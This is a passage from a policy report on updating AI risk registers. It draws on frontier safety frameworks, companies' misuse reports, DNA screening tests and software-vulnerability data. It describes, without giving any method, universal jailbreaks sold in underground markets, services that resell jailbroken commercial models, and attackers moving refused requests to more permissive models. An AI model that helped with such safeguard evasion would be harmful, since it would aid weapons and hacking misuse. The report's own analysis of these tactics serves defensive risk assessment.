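- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can.
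- If a competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

The first two are narrower than they look. "Highly capable" refers to models that can automate AI research, so a model that is dangerous only because of its hacking or biology skills would not qualify. The first also requires clear evidence that no competitor will catch up "soon", a term the policy does not define. With open models a few months behind, Anthropic might rarely have such evidence. The second stops applying if even one competitor with such a model is careless.

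Other companies have similar clauses. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 notes that some protections are much less effective unless the whole industry adopts them, and that whether the company adopts them may depend on what others do.

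Critics object that clauses like these let the least careful developer set the standard, since every other company can point to that developer's models. Anthropic replies that the least careful developers would also gain if everyone else paused. They would set the pace of development, and the developers that had paused would lose their ability to do safety research.

This is a reasonable argument for continuing to develop models, but a poor one for weakening the safeguards on a hosted model, because safeguarding a model usually sacrifices far less than withholding it. Anthropic seems to accept this distinction, since it plans to maintain or improve its current protections against chemical and biological weapons regardless of what other companies do.

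The word "unavoidably" also matters, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas a rival that hosts its model could still add safeguards. The marginal-risk argument is strongest when it is based on an open-weight model that independent tests have shown to be equally dangerous. It is weak when based on a rival's hosted service, and weaker still when based on a model that is only expected to be released.

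A hosted model can help others create an open model through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. This takes much less computing power than starting from scratch. In its July statement, Anthropic blames large-scale distillation for bringing Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, also thinks that Kimi K3 is "somewhat distilled". A developer that did little to prevent distillation of its model would shorten the lag, and could then cite the shorter lag to argue that its own safeguards mattered less. A safety case that relies on marginal risk should therefore explain what the developer has done to stop others from copying its model.

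### Adaptation buffers

In 2025, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, proposed a more constructive use for the lag. A new AI ability is expensive at first and only a few companies have it, but the cost then falls until almost anyone can use it. Toner doubts that governments can prevent this spread for long, but they can use the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer, to strengthen society's defences. AISI similarly describes the lag in hacking ability as preparation time for defenders who already have access to the best closed models.

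The buffer starts when a closed model first has the ability, which may be well before anyone reports it. GPT-6 Astra was in public rankings by 23 October 2026, but AISI did not announce until 1 December that the model could take over a hardened network. If open models follow four to seven months behind, an open equivalent would arrive between late February and late May 2027. By the time of the announcement, at least 39 days of the buffer had passed, leaving about three to six months.

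Whether this buffer is long enough depends on the defence. A company can install patches and tighten its access controls within a few months. Preparing vaccines against a new virus would take far longer, so for biology the buffer allows little more than quick measures, such as stricter checks on DNA orders.

The buffer may also help defenders less than it used to. The blogger thezvi put Kimi K3 about six months behind the frontier, a smaller gap than before, but added that "the months are denser now". If closed models improve twice as fast as they used to, a four-month lag covers as much progress as eight months once did, and defenders have to prepare for a larger jump in capability in the same time.

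Past lags also may not predict the next one. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. So when developers set a trigger, they should plan for a lag at the short end of the range. They can also give defenders more time to prepare by warning them when a model first shows a dangerous ability in internal tests, instead of waiting until its release.

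## Using developers' reports of AI misuse as evidence

Tests of open-weight models show what attackers could do with AI, but evidence of what they actually do comes from threat intelligence. This is collected and analysed information about who is attempting harm, how, and with what success. AI companies are well placed to gather it because they can see much of what people ask their models to do, and several publish reports on the misuse they find.

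Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It has cases in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation.

### How a case gets into a report

Staff first have to detect the misuse, investigate it and work out who is responsible. They then disrupt it, usually by banning accounts, share what they know with others who can act on it, and decide what to publish.

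One of Anthropic's biology cases shows the whole process. In May 2026 an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have made a virus more dangerous and was to take place at a military research institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The platform's operator was back within days. Anthropic published the case about four months after the blocked request, without naming the institutions or countries.

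Other cases start with a tip from an outsider. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after hearing from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project. Attribution is often the least certain step. For example, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency but could not confirm who had paid for the articles.

A case of misuse can go unreported because a filter misses it, investigators fail to connect the accounts involved, or the developer decides that the case is too sensitive or too ordinary to publish.

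### Anthropic's findings on hacking and biology

Anthropic judges uplift in hacking by how AI changes the speed, scale and depth of an attacker's work. One intruder went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Another broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Uplift is the difference AI makes, so to calculate it Anthropic would also need to know how long the same people would have taken without AI, which it can only estimate.

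For a safety case, the most important conclusion of Anthropic's report is that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably shows who is behind it. A lone activist, several criminals and a state espionage group all ran campaigns against many victims. A year earlier, such campaigns would have required teams of skilled people. Many safety cases sort attackers into levels, such as novices, criminal gangs and states, and assume that each level has certain abilities. Anthropic now considers intent the main difference between these groups. Intent is harder to observe than ability, so a register that relies on these levels needs evidence about the attackers, such as who they are and how they were trained.

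Anthropic adds that people still choose the targets and decide how to profit from an attack. It also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because humans directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

The five biology cases involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. Its filters blocked the request in the first case. In the second, they limited a bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In the third, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The filters did little to impede the last two cases, which concerned toxins, because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons.

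Anthropic presents these cases as evidence that researchers linked to certain states routinely evade its controls, and says the cases do not show that an attack is imminent. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* went further, reporting that researchers had used the models to develop biological weapons. Anyone updating a register should therefore read Anthropic's original report.

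One premise in the worked register was that anyone who tries to use the model for a biological attack has less than $50,000 and no laboratory training. Anthropic's cases do not meet that entry's trigger, a confirmed case outside those limits, because nobody has shown that these scientists were planning an attack. But the cases show that trained people with laboratories use the model covertly, so the premise now depends entirely on none of them intending harm. The premise's owner should probably lower the 85% confidence that it will hold for a year.

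The first case is more directly relevant to the premise that banned users need a long time to get a new account, which the misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues relies on. This operator needed only days. One well-organised platform may not be typical of novices working alone, but the developer should find out how quickly other banned users return.

### How the companies' reports differ

OpenAI has published reports on misuse for about two and a half years. A June 2025 report covered 10 cases, but lately it has also published shorter ones. In August, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covered one case, and in October, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered two.

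*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes the October cases. Russian operatives ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. Some of its false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. An Iranian group placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI thought both operations closely resembled those from before AI, although AI had made some of the work easier.

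Google's reports draw on a wider range of evidence. In May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) used data from its Gemini models, its research on attackers, and investigations by Mandiant, its incident response business. Mandiant can see what happened to a victim even if the attacker used another company's model. In November, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reported that Google had found automated attack tools succeeding on their own but leaving conspicuous traces. This is a reason for a safety case to keep the premise that defenders can notice automated attacks, at least for now.

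Microsoft published a report in July on part of a Russian espionage campaign that it called CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic reported on the same campaign in September, after finding that the group behind it had used Claude throughout its operations.

| Company | Recent reports | What the latest one covers | How it is organised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March, August and November 2025, September 2026 | The "most notable and novel" cases from about nine months | By type of harm |
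| OpenAI | February, August and October 2026 | Two influence operations | By operation |
| Google | February, May, September and November 2026 | Misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools | By changes in attackers' behaviour |

Anthropic and OpenAI give many figures in their case reports, but these can be misleading without a measure of the outcome. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles but attracted little attention. Anthropic therefore rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories based on how far content spreads. It put the French network in the second category and the operation in the Central African Republic, which broadcast daily on local radio, in the fourth.

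Neither company connects its misuse cases to the premises of a safety case, so readers have to work out which premises are affected. Anthropic comes closest in its biology section, where it concludes that its filters work in the areas they were designed for but cannot reliably separate good uses from bad ones elsewhere.

### Changing a register entry after one case

In spring 2026 a single French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the attacker had gained internal access to at least 14 of them.

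Suppose another developer's safety case assumes that only teams of skilled people can attack many organisations in one campaign. The table shows how the register entry for that assumption might change. Apart from the activist's case, all the details are invented.

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Only teams of skilled people can break into ten or more organisations in one campaign | No more than 400 people or groups a year attempt a campaign on this scale |
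| Evidence | Interviews with 15 incident responders, October 2025 | Published cases and a new survey of incident responders, October 2026 |
| Confidence that it will hold for a year | 80% | 50% |
| Trigger | One confirmed campaign by a lone attacker | An estimate above 300 |
| Response | Recount the possible attackers | Repeat the risk estimate and review access to hacking help |
| History | None | September 2026: one person broke into at least 14 organisations |

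The developer needs a replacement premise because the old one limited the number of attackers in its risk estimate. If the estimate goes from 40 skilled teams to 400 possible attackers, expected harm rises tenfold, assuming each attacker is as active and damaging as each team was. Lone attackers may each do less damage, but the developer would need evidence for that.

One counterexample is enough to refute a premise containing "only", but the case is poor evidence for the new figure of 400 because it does not show how common such attackers are. Anthropic describes the activist as working alone but does not report how much training they had, so the case refutes the need for a team more clearly than the need for skill.

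Google's findings support the same conclusion. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, covers Google's September report, and CyberInsider adds that one criminal actor built and launched a large credential-theft operation in less than six hours. This support is useful because some of Google's evidence comes from investigating attacks from the victims' side, so it does not depend on what Anthropic can see.

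Misuse reports can also affect entries that seem unrelated to misuse. Anthropic reports that Moonshot AI secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as its own Kimi model's. If so, anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot AI's service at the time may partly have been testing Claude. A developer that tests an open-weight model on its maker's servers before release should therefore repeat the test on the downloaded version.

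### What the published cases leave out

Anthropic states that the misuse cases it reports are not typical. Companies have good reason to report unusual cases, which tell other defenders something new, but readers cannot use them to estimate how often any kind of misuse happens. The Georgetown researcher Josh Goldstein warned in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* that people "should not over-index" on an early OpenAI report on influence operations.

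A rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of accounts that investigators checked or the total number of attacks. Suppose 50 groups misuse a model each year and a developer detects 20% of them in the first year and 40% in the second. If it publishes every case it finds, it will report 10 cases and then 20, so misuse will appear to have doubled although only detection improved.

Anthropic comes closer to giving a count in its biology section. It searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable potential for harm, but Anthropic does not say how many. If it repeated the search every quarter by the same method and published both the total and the number with notable potential for harm, these figures could serve as an indicator in a register.

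A company also sees little of what people do with other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in their work. In Anthropic's first biology case, the platform began using more permissive models for the requests that Claude would refuse. Better safeguards can therefore make misuse disappear from a company's records while it continues elsewhere. When people misuse an open-weight model on their own computers, nobody sees it unless they make a mistake or attack someone who investigates.

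A company may be unable to read everything even on its own service. Some customers of the same platform used Claude under arrangements in which Anthropic keeps no record of the content. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. This may be because these models' safeguards and limited access kept attackers away, or because the attackers who did get through hid their activity better.

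Commercial interest can influence which cases a developer reports and how it presents them. On the day of its November report, Google also published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes its own security product. Distillation is the misuse that most directly harms Anthropic's business, and Anthropic reports very large counts of it, including over 151 million exchanges that it attributes to Alibaba. The figures may still be right, but a register owner should give more weight to findings that embarrass their publisher, such as the banned operator's return within days.

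Finally, the reports arrive late. The activist's campaign took place in spring, so other developers could have relied on the old premise for three months or more after it failed. Cases from December 2025 were about nine months old when Anthropic published them. The earliest article OpenAI identified in the Iranian operation dates from July 2025, 15 months before the report. A developer's investigators should therefore tell the register's owners about a relevant case as soon as they confirm it, before the public report.

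### What it means to find nothing

Many premises depend on something being absent. For example, a safety case for a hosted model may assume that no serious bypass, such as a reliable jailbreak, is circulating among criminals. The developer can look for one, but how informative it is to find nothing depends on how likely the search was to find a bypass if one existed.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a serious bypass is circulating, and a search would find it 30% of the time if it were. In 100 such situations, a bypass exists in 20, and the search finds 6 of them and misses 14. The search also finds nothing in the 80 situations without a bypass, so it finds nothing 94 times in total, and a bypass exists in 14 of those. Finding nothing therefore lowers the chance that a bypass is circulating only from 20% to about 15%.

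In general, if p is the chance that a bypass exists before the search and d is the chance that the search would find it, then after an empty search

P(bypass exists) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

This assumes that the search never reports a bypass that does not exist. With p at 20%, the results are:

| Chance that the search would find a bypass | Chance that one exists after an empty search |
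|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 60% | 9% |
| 90% | 2% |

To bring the chance below 5%, the search would have to find a bypass almost 80% of the time.

Anthropic faces this problem with universal jailbreaks, which work on many questions within a subject. According to its *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company pays contractors to search the deep and dark web, the parts of the internet that ordinary search engines do not cover. The contractors look for jailbreaks relevant to chemical and biological weapons, markets that sell these jailbreaks, and leaked credentials, especially from customers whom Anthropic has exempted from its filters.

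Since May 2025 these searches had found no universal jailbreaks in private spaces. Anthropic says it is hard to know whether none existed or the contractors could not get into the places where they might be found. This means the company does not know d in the formula, so it cannot say how much the empty searches should reassure anyone.

An earlier Anthropic estimate gives a rough starting point. The company expected a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak to be available on at most one day in 5 to 10, or a chance of at most 10% to 20% on any given day. But "publicly known" means that an ordinary internet search can find the jailbreak, so the contractors should nearly always notice it. Privately shared jailbreaks could be more common or less common, and they are much harder to detect.

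Searching again may not help much. If four quarterly searches each had an independent 30% chance of finding the bypass, four empty results would reduce the chance that it existed from 20% to about 6%. But if the contractors miss it because they can't get into a forum, the next three searches will miss it for the same reason, and the chance will stay at about 15%, where it was after the first search. Contractors may also be looking for the wrong thing. In February 2026 Google reported on underground services that claimed to have their own models but relied on jailbroken commercial ones. Customers of such a service don't need to see the jailbreak, so a search for its text could find nothing even if people used it every day.

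A second method that fails for different reasons would help more than repeating the first. One candidate is offline monitoring, where slower, more thorough software checks past conversations for jailbreaks people have used. Anthropic has given this lower priority because it did not find the results useful enough to act on. If such monitoring had an independent 50% chance of noticing the bypass, the two methods together would miss it 35% of the time instead of 70%. If neither found anything, the chance of a bypass would fall to 8%.

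A developer could also test its contractors by having someone they do not know post ten harmless imitation jailbreaks where real ones might appear, then counting how many the contractors report. If they reported three, the best estimate of d would be 30%, although with such a small test the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the contractors then found no bypass in their search, the chance of one would still be between 8% and 19%. The register should include this range and describe where the contractors looked, because "no bypass found" on its own would make the result sound more certain than it is.

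### Sharing findings and building a feed for premises

Companies already share more information about misuse than they publish. For example, Anthropic told other AI companies how the operators of a network of fake dating apps had used their models, and gave Apple and Google details to help them identify the apps. It also shares information with governments, which can investigate or arrest people whom a company can only ban.

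Sharing matters because each company sees a different part of the same activity. Anthropic linked its case in the Central African Republic to Politology, a Russian organisation connected with the former Wagner Group. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI found signs linking its Latin American case to the same organisation. Someone who read only one report would miss the activity on the other continent, and adding up the cases might count one organisation twice.

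If two companies pooled their case lists, they could also use the overlap to estimate how many operations both had missed, as two teams of horizon scanners can. The estimate would be rough, because attackers who use several models are more likely to appear on both lists, and attackers who avoid commercial models will appear on neither.

A feed designed for tracking premises would need information that the published reports mostly lack:

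- The premise that each case affects, such as how quickly banned users return.
- The dates when the activity began, when the company noticed it and when it told others.
- The attacker's training, money and number of helpers, with a confidence rating for each.
- The other models and tools that the attacker used, where the company knows them.
- The number of cases behind each example, such as how many banned operators the company followed and how many came back within a month.
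- The searches that found nothing, with an estimate of how likely they were to succeed.

Some of this information would help attackers, particularly the details of searches that failed, so a feed would probably need a confidential version for developers and governments and a shorter one for the public. Whoever ran it would also need the trust of competing companies. But a developer could start with its own cases. Anthropic's February Risk Report already lists several assumptions that its threat intelligence work is meant to check. One is that jailbreaks do not sell for more than the company's own rewards of up to $45,000 for reporting them. If its next misuse report gave the latest evidence on each assumption, including those for which it had found none, other developers could update their registers directly.

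## Measuring the state of defences: DNA synthesis screening and software patching

Misuse reports describe attackers, but whether an attack does harm also depends on its target. A risk estimate therefore contains premises about defences, such as how often DNA suppliers stop dangerous orders or how quickly hospitals install security patches. The defender-side baseline is the measured state of these protections. In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) asked governments to make DNA screening compulsory and set binding patching schedules for critical infrastructure.

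These premises can improve as well as worsen. If hospitals start installing patches in 2 days instead of 20, a hacking model becomes less dangerous even though its developer has changed nothing. The developer may lower its risk estimate, but only once hospitals are patching faster.

### What DNA suppliers screen

Companies that make DNA to order can use sequence screening, which compares an order with DNA from dangerous organisms and genes for toxins, and customer screening, which establishes who the buyer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* calls for both.

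Most screening so far has been voluntary. According to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), five large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, three years after a journalist had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat.

ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) reports an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened. This is similar to the consortium's older estimate that its members had about 80% of industry capacity, leaving about 20% outside it. But suppliers' share of capacity may differ from their share of orders, and some suppliers outside the consortium also screen, so nobody knows the true share of orders that go unscreened.

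Screening looks less widespread when people count suppliers instead of orders. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) counts only about 200 suppliers, probably because it leaves out companies that make only shorter pieces of DNA. These figures can all be right if a few large suppliers that screen receive most of the orders, or if some suppliers screen without advertising it.

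Suppliers that screen can still miss dangerous sequences. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run monthly tests since August 2025. Suppliers receive 1,000 sequences and decide which to flag. Of these, 200 are dangerous, 200 are harmless and 600 do not count towards the score. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* reports that in July 2026 the median supplier caught 96.75% of the dangerous sequences, which means missing six or seven out of 200.

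To pass, a supplier must catch more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and label more than 75% of all scored sequences correctly. A supplier that caught 191 dangerous sequences could wrongly flag 90 of the 200 harmless ones and still pass. That is a sensible balance for a safety test. However, suppliers know they are being tested, and those that volunteer may screen better than those that don't. The results are anonymous, so a developer cannot tell which suppliers did badly.

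NIST has also placed real orders. In 2025 it needed fragments of viral DNA for reference materials, and one supplier flagged its order and asked for more information. NIST then sent the same order to others. Of twelve orders, suppliers asked questions about nine and processed the other three without follow-up. Those three may not all be screening failures, since a supplier could have flagged the sequence and recognised NIST as a legitimate customer. Because NIST is a legitimate customer, the exercise also does not show whether suppliers would have refused a buyer who had no good answer to their questions.

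The most relevant tests remain unpublished. IFP's report describes a 2025 study suggesting that many suppliers had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Critics disputed its methods, but IFP adds that several unpublished studies support the general conclusion. The researchers withheld them partly to avoid revealing particular weaknesses. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, including a company that develops screening tools, wrote the report. Its conclusion may well be right, but a register's owner cannot check the failure rates without confidential access to the studies.

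*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports tests of four screening tools on sequences that AI had redesigned. All four had recently been updated to handle such sequences. Two detected even short fragments reliably, and the other two improved after a further upgrade. This is evidence that the software is getting better, but better software does not help with suppliers that don't use any.

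### Why coverage is not the chance of stopping an order

Let c be the share of suppliers that screen orders, and s the chance that one of them stops a dangerous order. If a buyer chooses a supplier at random, the chance that the supplier stops a dangerous order is c × s. With c at 80% and s at NIST's median of 96.75%, this is about 77%.

In the worked register, the premise about DNA screening required suppliers to stop 95% of dangerous orders. With s at 96.75%, more than 98% of suppliers would have to screen. The entry's evidence was that suppliers had stopped 97 of 100 test orders, so its owner should check which suppliers received those orders. If the developer tested only suppliers it knew to screen, the test measured s but not c, the share of suppliers that screen.

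A buyer whose order fails may also try again. Suppose that each refusal has a chance r of ending the attempt, because the buyer gives up or the supplier's report leads to an arrest. The chance that the buyer eventually gets the DNA is then

P = (1 − cs) / (1 − cs(1 − r))

The table applies this to ten invented groups a year that have a workable plan and need DNA, with r at 50%.

| Situation | Suppliers that screen | Chance that they stop an order | First orders that fail | Groups that get the DNA |
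|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little screening | 10% | 95% | 10% | 9.5 |
| Twice as much screening | 20% | 95% | 19% | 9.0 |
| Widespread screening | 80% | 95% | 76% | 3.9 |
| Widespread screening with better software | 80% | 99% | 79% | 3.4 |
| Nearly universal screening | 95% | 95% | 90% | 1.8 |
| Widespread screening, but buyers know who does not screen | 80% | 95% | None | 10 |

The estimated risk is the last column multiplied by the chance that a group with the DNA causes harm and by the damage it would do. Moving from widespread to nearly universal screening would therefore cut this risk by more than half without any change to AI models, while better software would reduce it much less.

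A more detailed model in IFP's report also includes deterrence before the first order. In it, raising coverage from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, but the benefits grow quickly once coverage passes 50% to 60%. IFP therefore proposes a target for 2030 of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers, with 90% of suppliers correctly identifying dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) repeated these targets in November in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. IFP says that nothing special happens at exactly 80%, so a safety case should not treat that figure as the point where screening starts to work.

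### Screening rules in the US, the UK and the EU

The White House issued a new screening policy on 5 November 2026, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA) with a screening service that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The previous rules relied on suppliers' own statements, but NIST will now test suppliers and screening services.

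The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. An attacker is unlikely to be spending a federal research grant, so the policy mainly helps if suppliers screen all their customers the same way. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American requirements could also spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want access to the US market. IFP knows of at least one German supplier that adopted better screening for this reason, which is encouraging but weak evidence.

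The British government named compulsory screening as a priority in 2025. In January 2026, DSIT and RAND Europe were still surveying users of synthetic DNA about screening policy. The EU's Biotech Act includes screening provisions, but IFP wrote in June that governments had not yet implemented mandates. About 25% of suppliers of gene-length DNA are in the United States, 33% in China and 11% in the EU. If all three required screening and every supplier there complied, only about 70% of suppliers would screen because the law required it, and voluntary screening elsewhere would have to make up the rest of IFP's target.

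The American policy may also have the side effect of helping bad actors work out which suppliers to avoid. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, which researchers need in order to comply. IFP's report warns against such lists for this reason. The share of suppliers that screen could therefore rise while some buyers moved closer to the last row of the table. A public indicator of coverage should give totals without naming suppliers.

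### Twice as many software flaws

Public databases give each newly disclosed software flaw an identifier, usually called a CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that sells data on these flaws, had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November. Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the rise to people using AI to search for flaws.

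VulnCheck also finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, so an indicator based on that share would show no change. But the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled, from about 670 (1.4% of 48,150) to 1,400 (1.4% of 100,000). A hospital's workload depends on the number, because its staff have to deal with each flaw that affects their systems.

The average can also stay steady while the rate for some flaws changes. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July that attackers had exploited about 1% of the flaws AI had discovered. If such flaws made up half of the 2026 total, an overall share of 1.4% would mean that attackers had exploited 1.8% of the others. The overall share for 2026 may also rise, since attackers have had only days or weeks to exploit the newest flaws.

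The website Zero Day Clock tracks disclosed and exploited flaws but deliberately does not divide one number by the other. More organisations can now issue identifiers, which has increased the number of disclosed flaws without affecting the number of exploited ones. Lists of exploited flaws also use the date each flaw was added, not the date of the first attack. Both are good reasons not to rely on the 1.4% figure alone.

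Other counts also show an increase, but its size varies by source. Google found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 210, two-thirds more than in 2025. Google's numbers are far smaller than VulnCheck's, probably because Google counts fewer kinds of evidence as exploitation. An owner who switched between the two sources halfway through the year would see a large change caused only by the switch.

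### Time to exploitation and time to patch

Whether the extra flaws do harm depends on a race between attackers and defenders, which people measure with several quantities:

- Time to exploitation runs from the disclosure of a flaw to the first observed attack that uses it.
- Time to patch has two parts. The software's maker takes some time to release a fix after hearing of the flaw, and users take more time to install it.
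- A backlog is the number of known flaws that makers have not yet fixed, or the number of available patches that an organisation has not yet installed.

Attackers often exploit software flaws within a week of disclosure. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that figure from the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 exploited flaws between late 2024 and mid-2026. Attackers used 36% of them within a day of publication, another 27% within a week and another 22% within 30 days.

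According to CrowdSec's figures, if a hospital installs every patch 30 days after the flaw becomes public, attacks will already have started for 85% of the flaws that attackers ever use. Cutting the delay to a week reduces this to 63%, and cutting it to a day reduces it to 36%. These figures assume that a patch is available when the flaw becomes public, and they count attacks anywhere in the world, which may never reach this hospital. Even for a hospital that patches within a day, the premise that hospitals patch "before criminals exploit the flaws" is therefore false for many of the flaws that attackers use. A better premise for a safety case would be that hospitals can contain an attacker who gets in before they patch.

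An estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use OpenEMR, a free medical records system. In *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, Baines (2026) describes how VulnCheck published a batch of OpenEMR flaws on 8 November and then set up decoy servers in seven countries. The first attacks came the next day, and the decoys recorded more than 1,000 over the next 23 days. The attacks came from only 12 internet addresses, and attacks on decoys do not show how many real clinics suffered a break-in. But the US government's list of exploited flaws still included no OpenEMR flaws on 4 December, so a developer relying on it would have missed these attacks.

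These figures cover the attackers, and the defenders' speed is harder to measure because only the hospital knows when it installed a patch. Deadlines for software makers are easier to find. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's normal waiting period before disclosure from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. This gives makers a reason to hurry, but it doesn't make users install the patches, and it could expose more flaws before a fix is ready.

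### The repair backlog in Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let partner organisations use its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic reports some of the findings to open-source projects itself and tracks them in a public ledger. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reviewed the figures for VulnCheck in early September. VulnCheck published a second, more critical review in November, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The table's November figure for flaws awaiting a fix comes from Poireault (2026), *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

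| | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

In about two months, the backlog more than doubled and the number of fixes rose by 15. The ledger gained about 185 unfixed flaws for every new fix. This is strong evidence that AI can find flaws faster than the volunteers who maintain much open-source software can handle them. Anthropic had anticipated the problem in its framework, where it asked governments to fund enough staff to handle 10 to 100 times the current number of reports, each in less than seven days.

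The exact repair rate is much less certain. At 15 fixes every two months, clearing the backlog would take more than 50 years. Maintainers are probably not that slow, so some fixes must be missing from the ledger or reach it late. Later in November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed patches among 5,087 vulnerabilities. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gave the same total for vulnerabilities disclosed by 2 November. The two figures for fixes may differ because Anthropic counted them differently, rather than because maintainers fixed 412 flaws in four weeks.

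The choice of denominator matters even more. The 217 fixes are 0.6% of all findings, 3% of the entries in the public ledger and 4% of the flaws that were either fixed or waiting for a fix. The 0.6% figure is unfair to maintainers, because nobody has told them about most of the findings. Using the higher count, 629 out of 5,087, the share is 12%. Someone could make the programme look like a failure or a modest success just by choosing which of these percentages to report.

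Some findings also turn out not to be security flaws. Outside reviewers had examined 6,376 findings by November and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. But the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. They may apply a stricter definition than the reviewers, and one project is a small sample. Still, a backlog of 4,866 reports may contain considerably fewer flaws that an attacker could use.

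Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and fix flaws in their own products without telling the public, so the programme may have done more good than its critics can measure. The ledger also cannot show how many users have installed a fix, or whether an attacker has found the same flaw independently.

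### Comparing the evidence from the two fields

| | DNA screening | Software patching |
|---|---|---|
| Who collects the data | NIST, industry groups and researchers who test suppliers | Mostly security companies, along with some public agencies |
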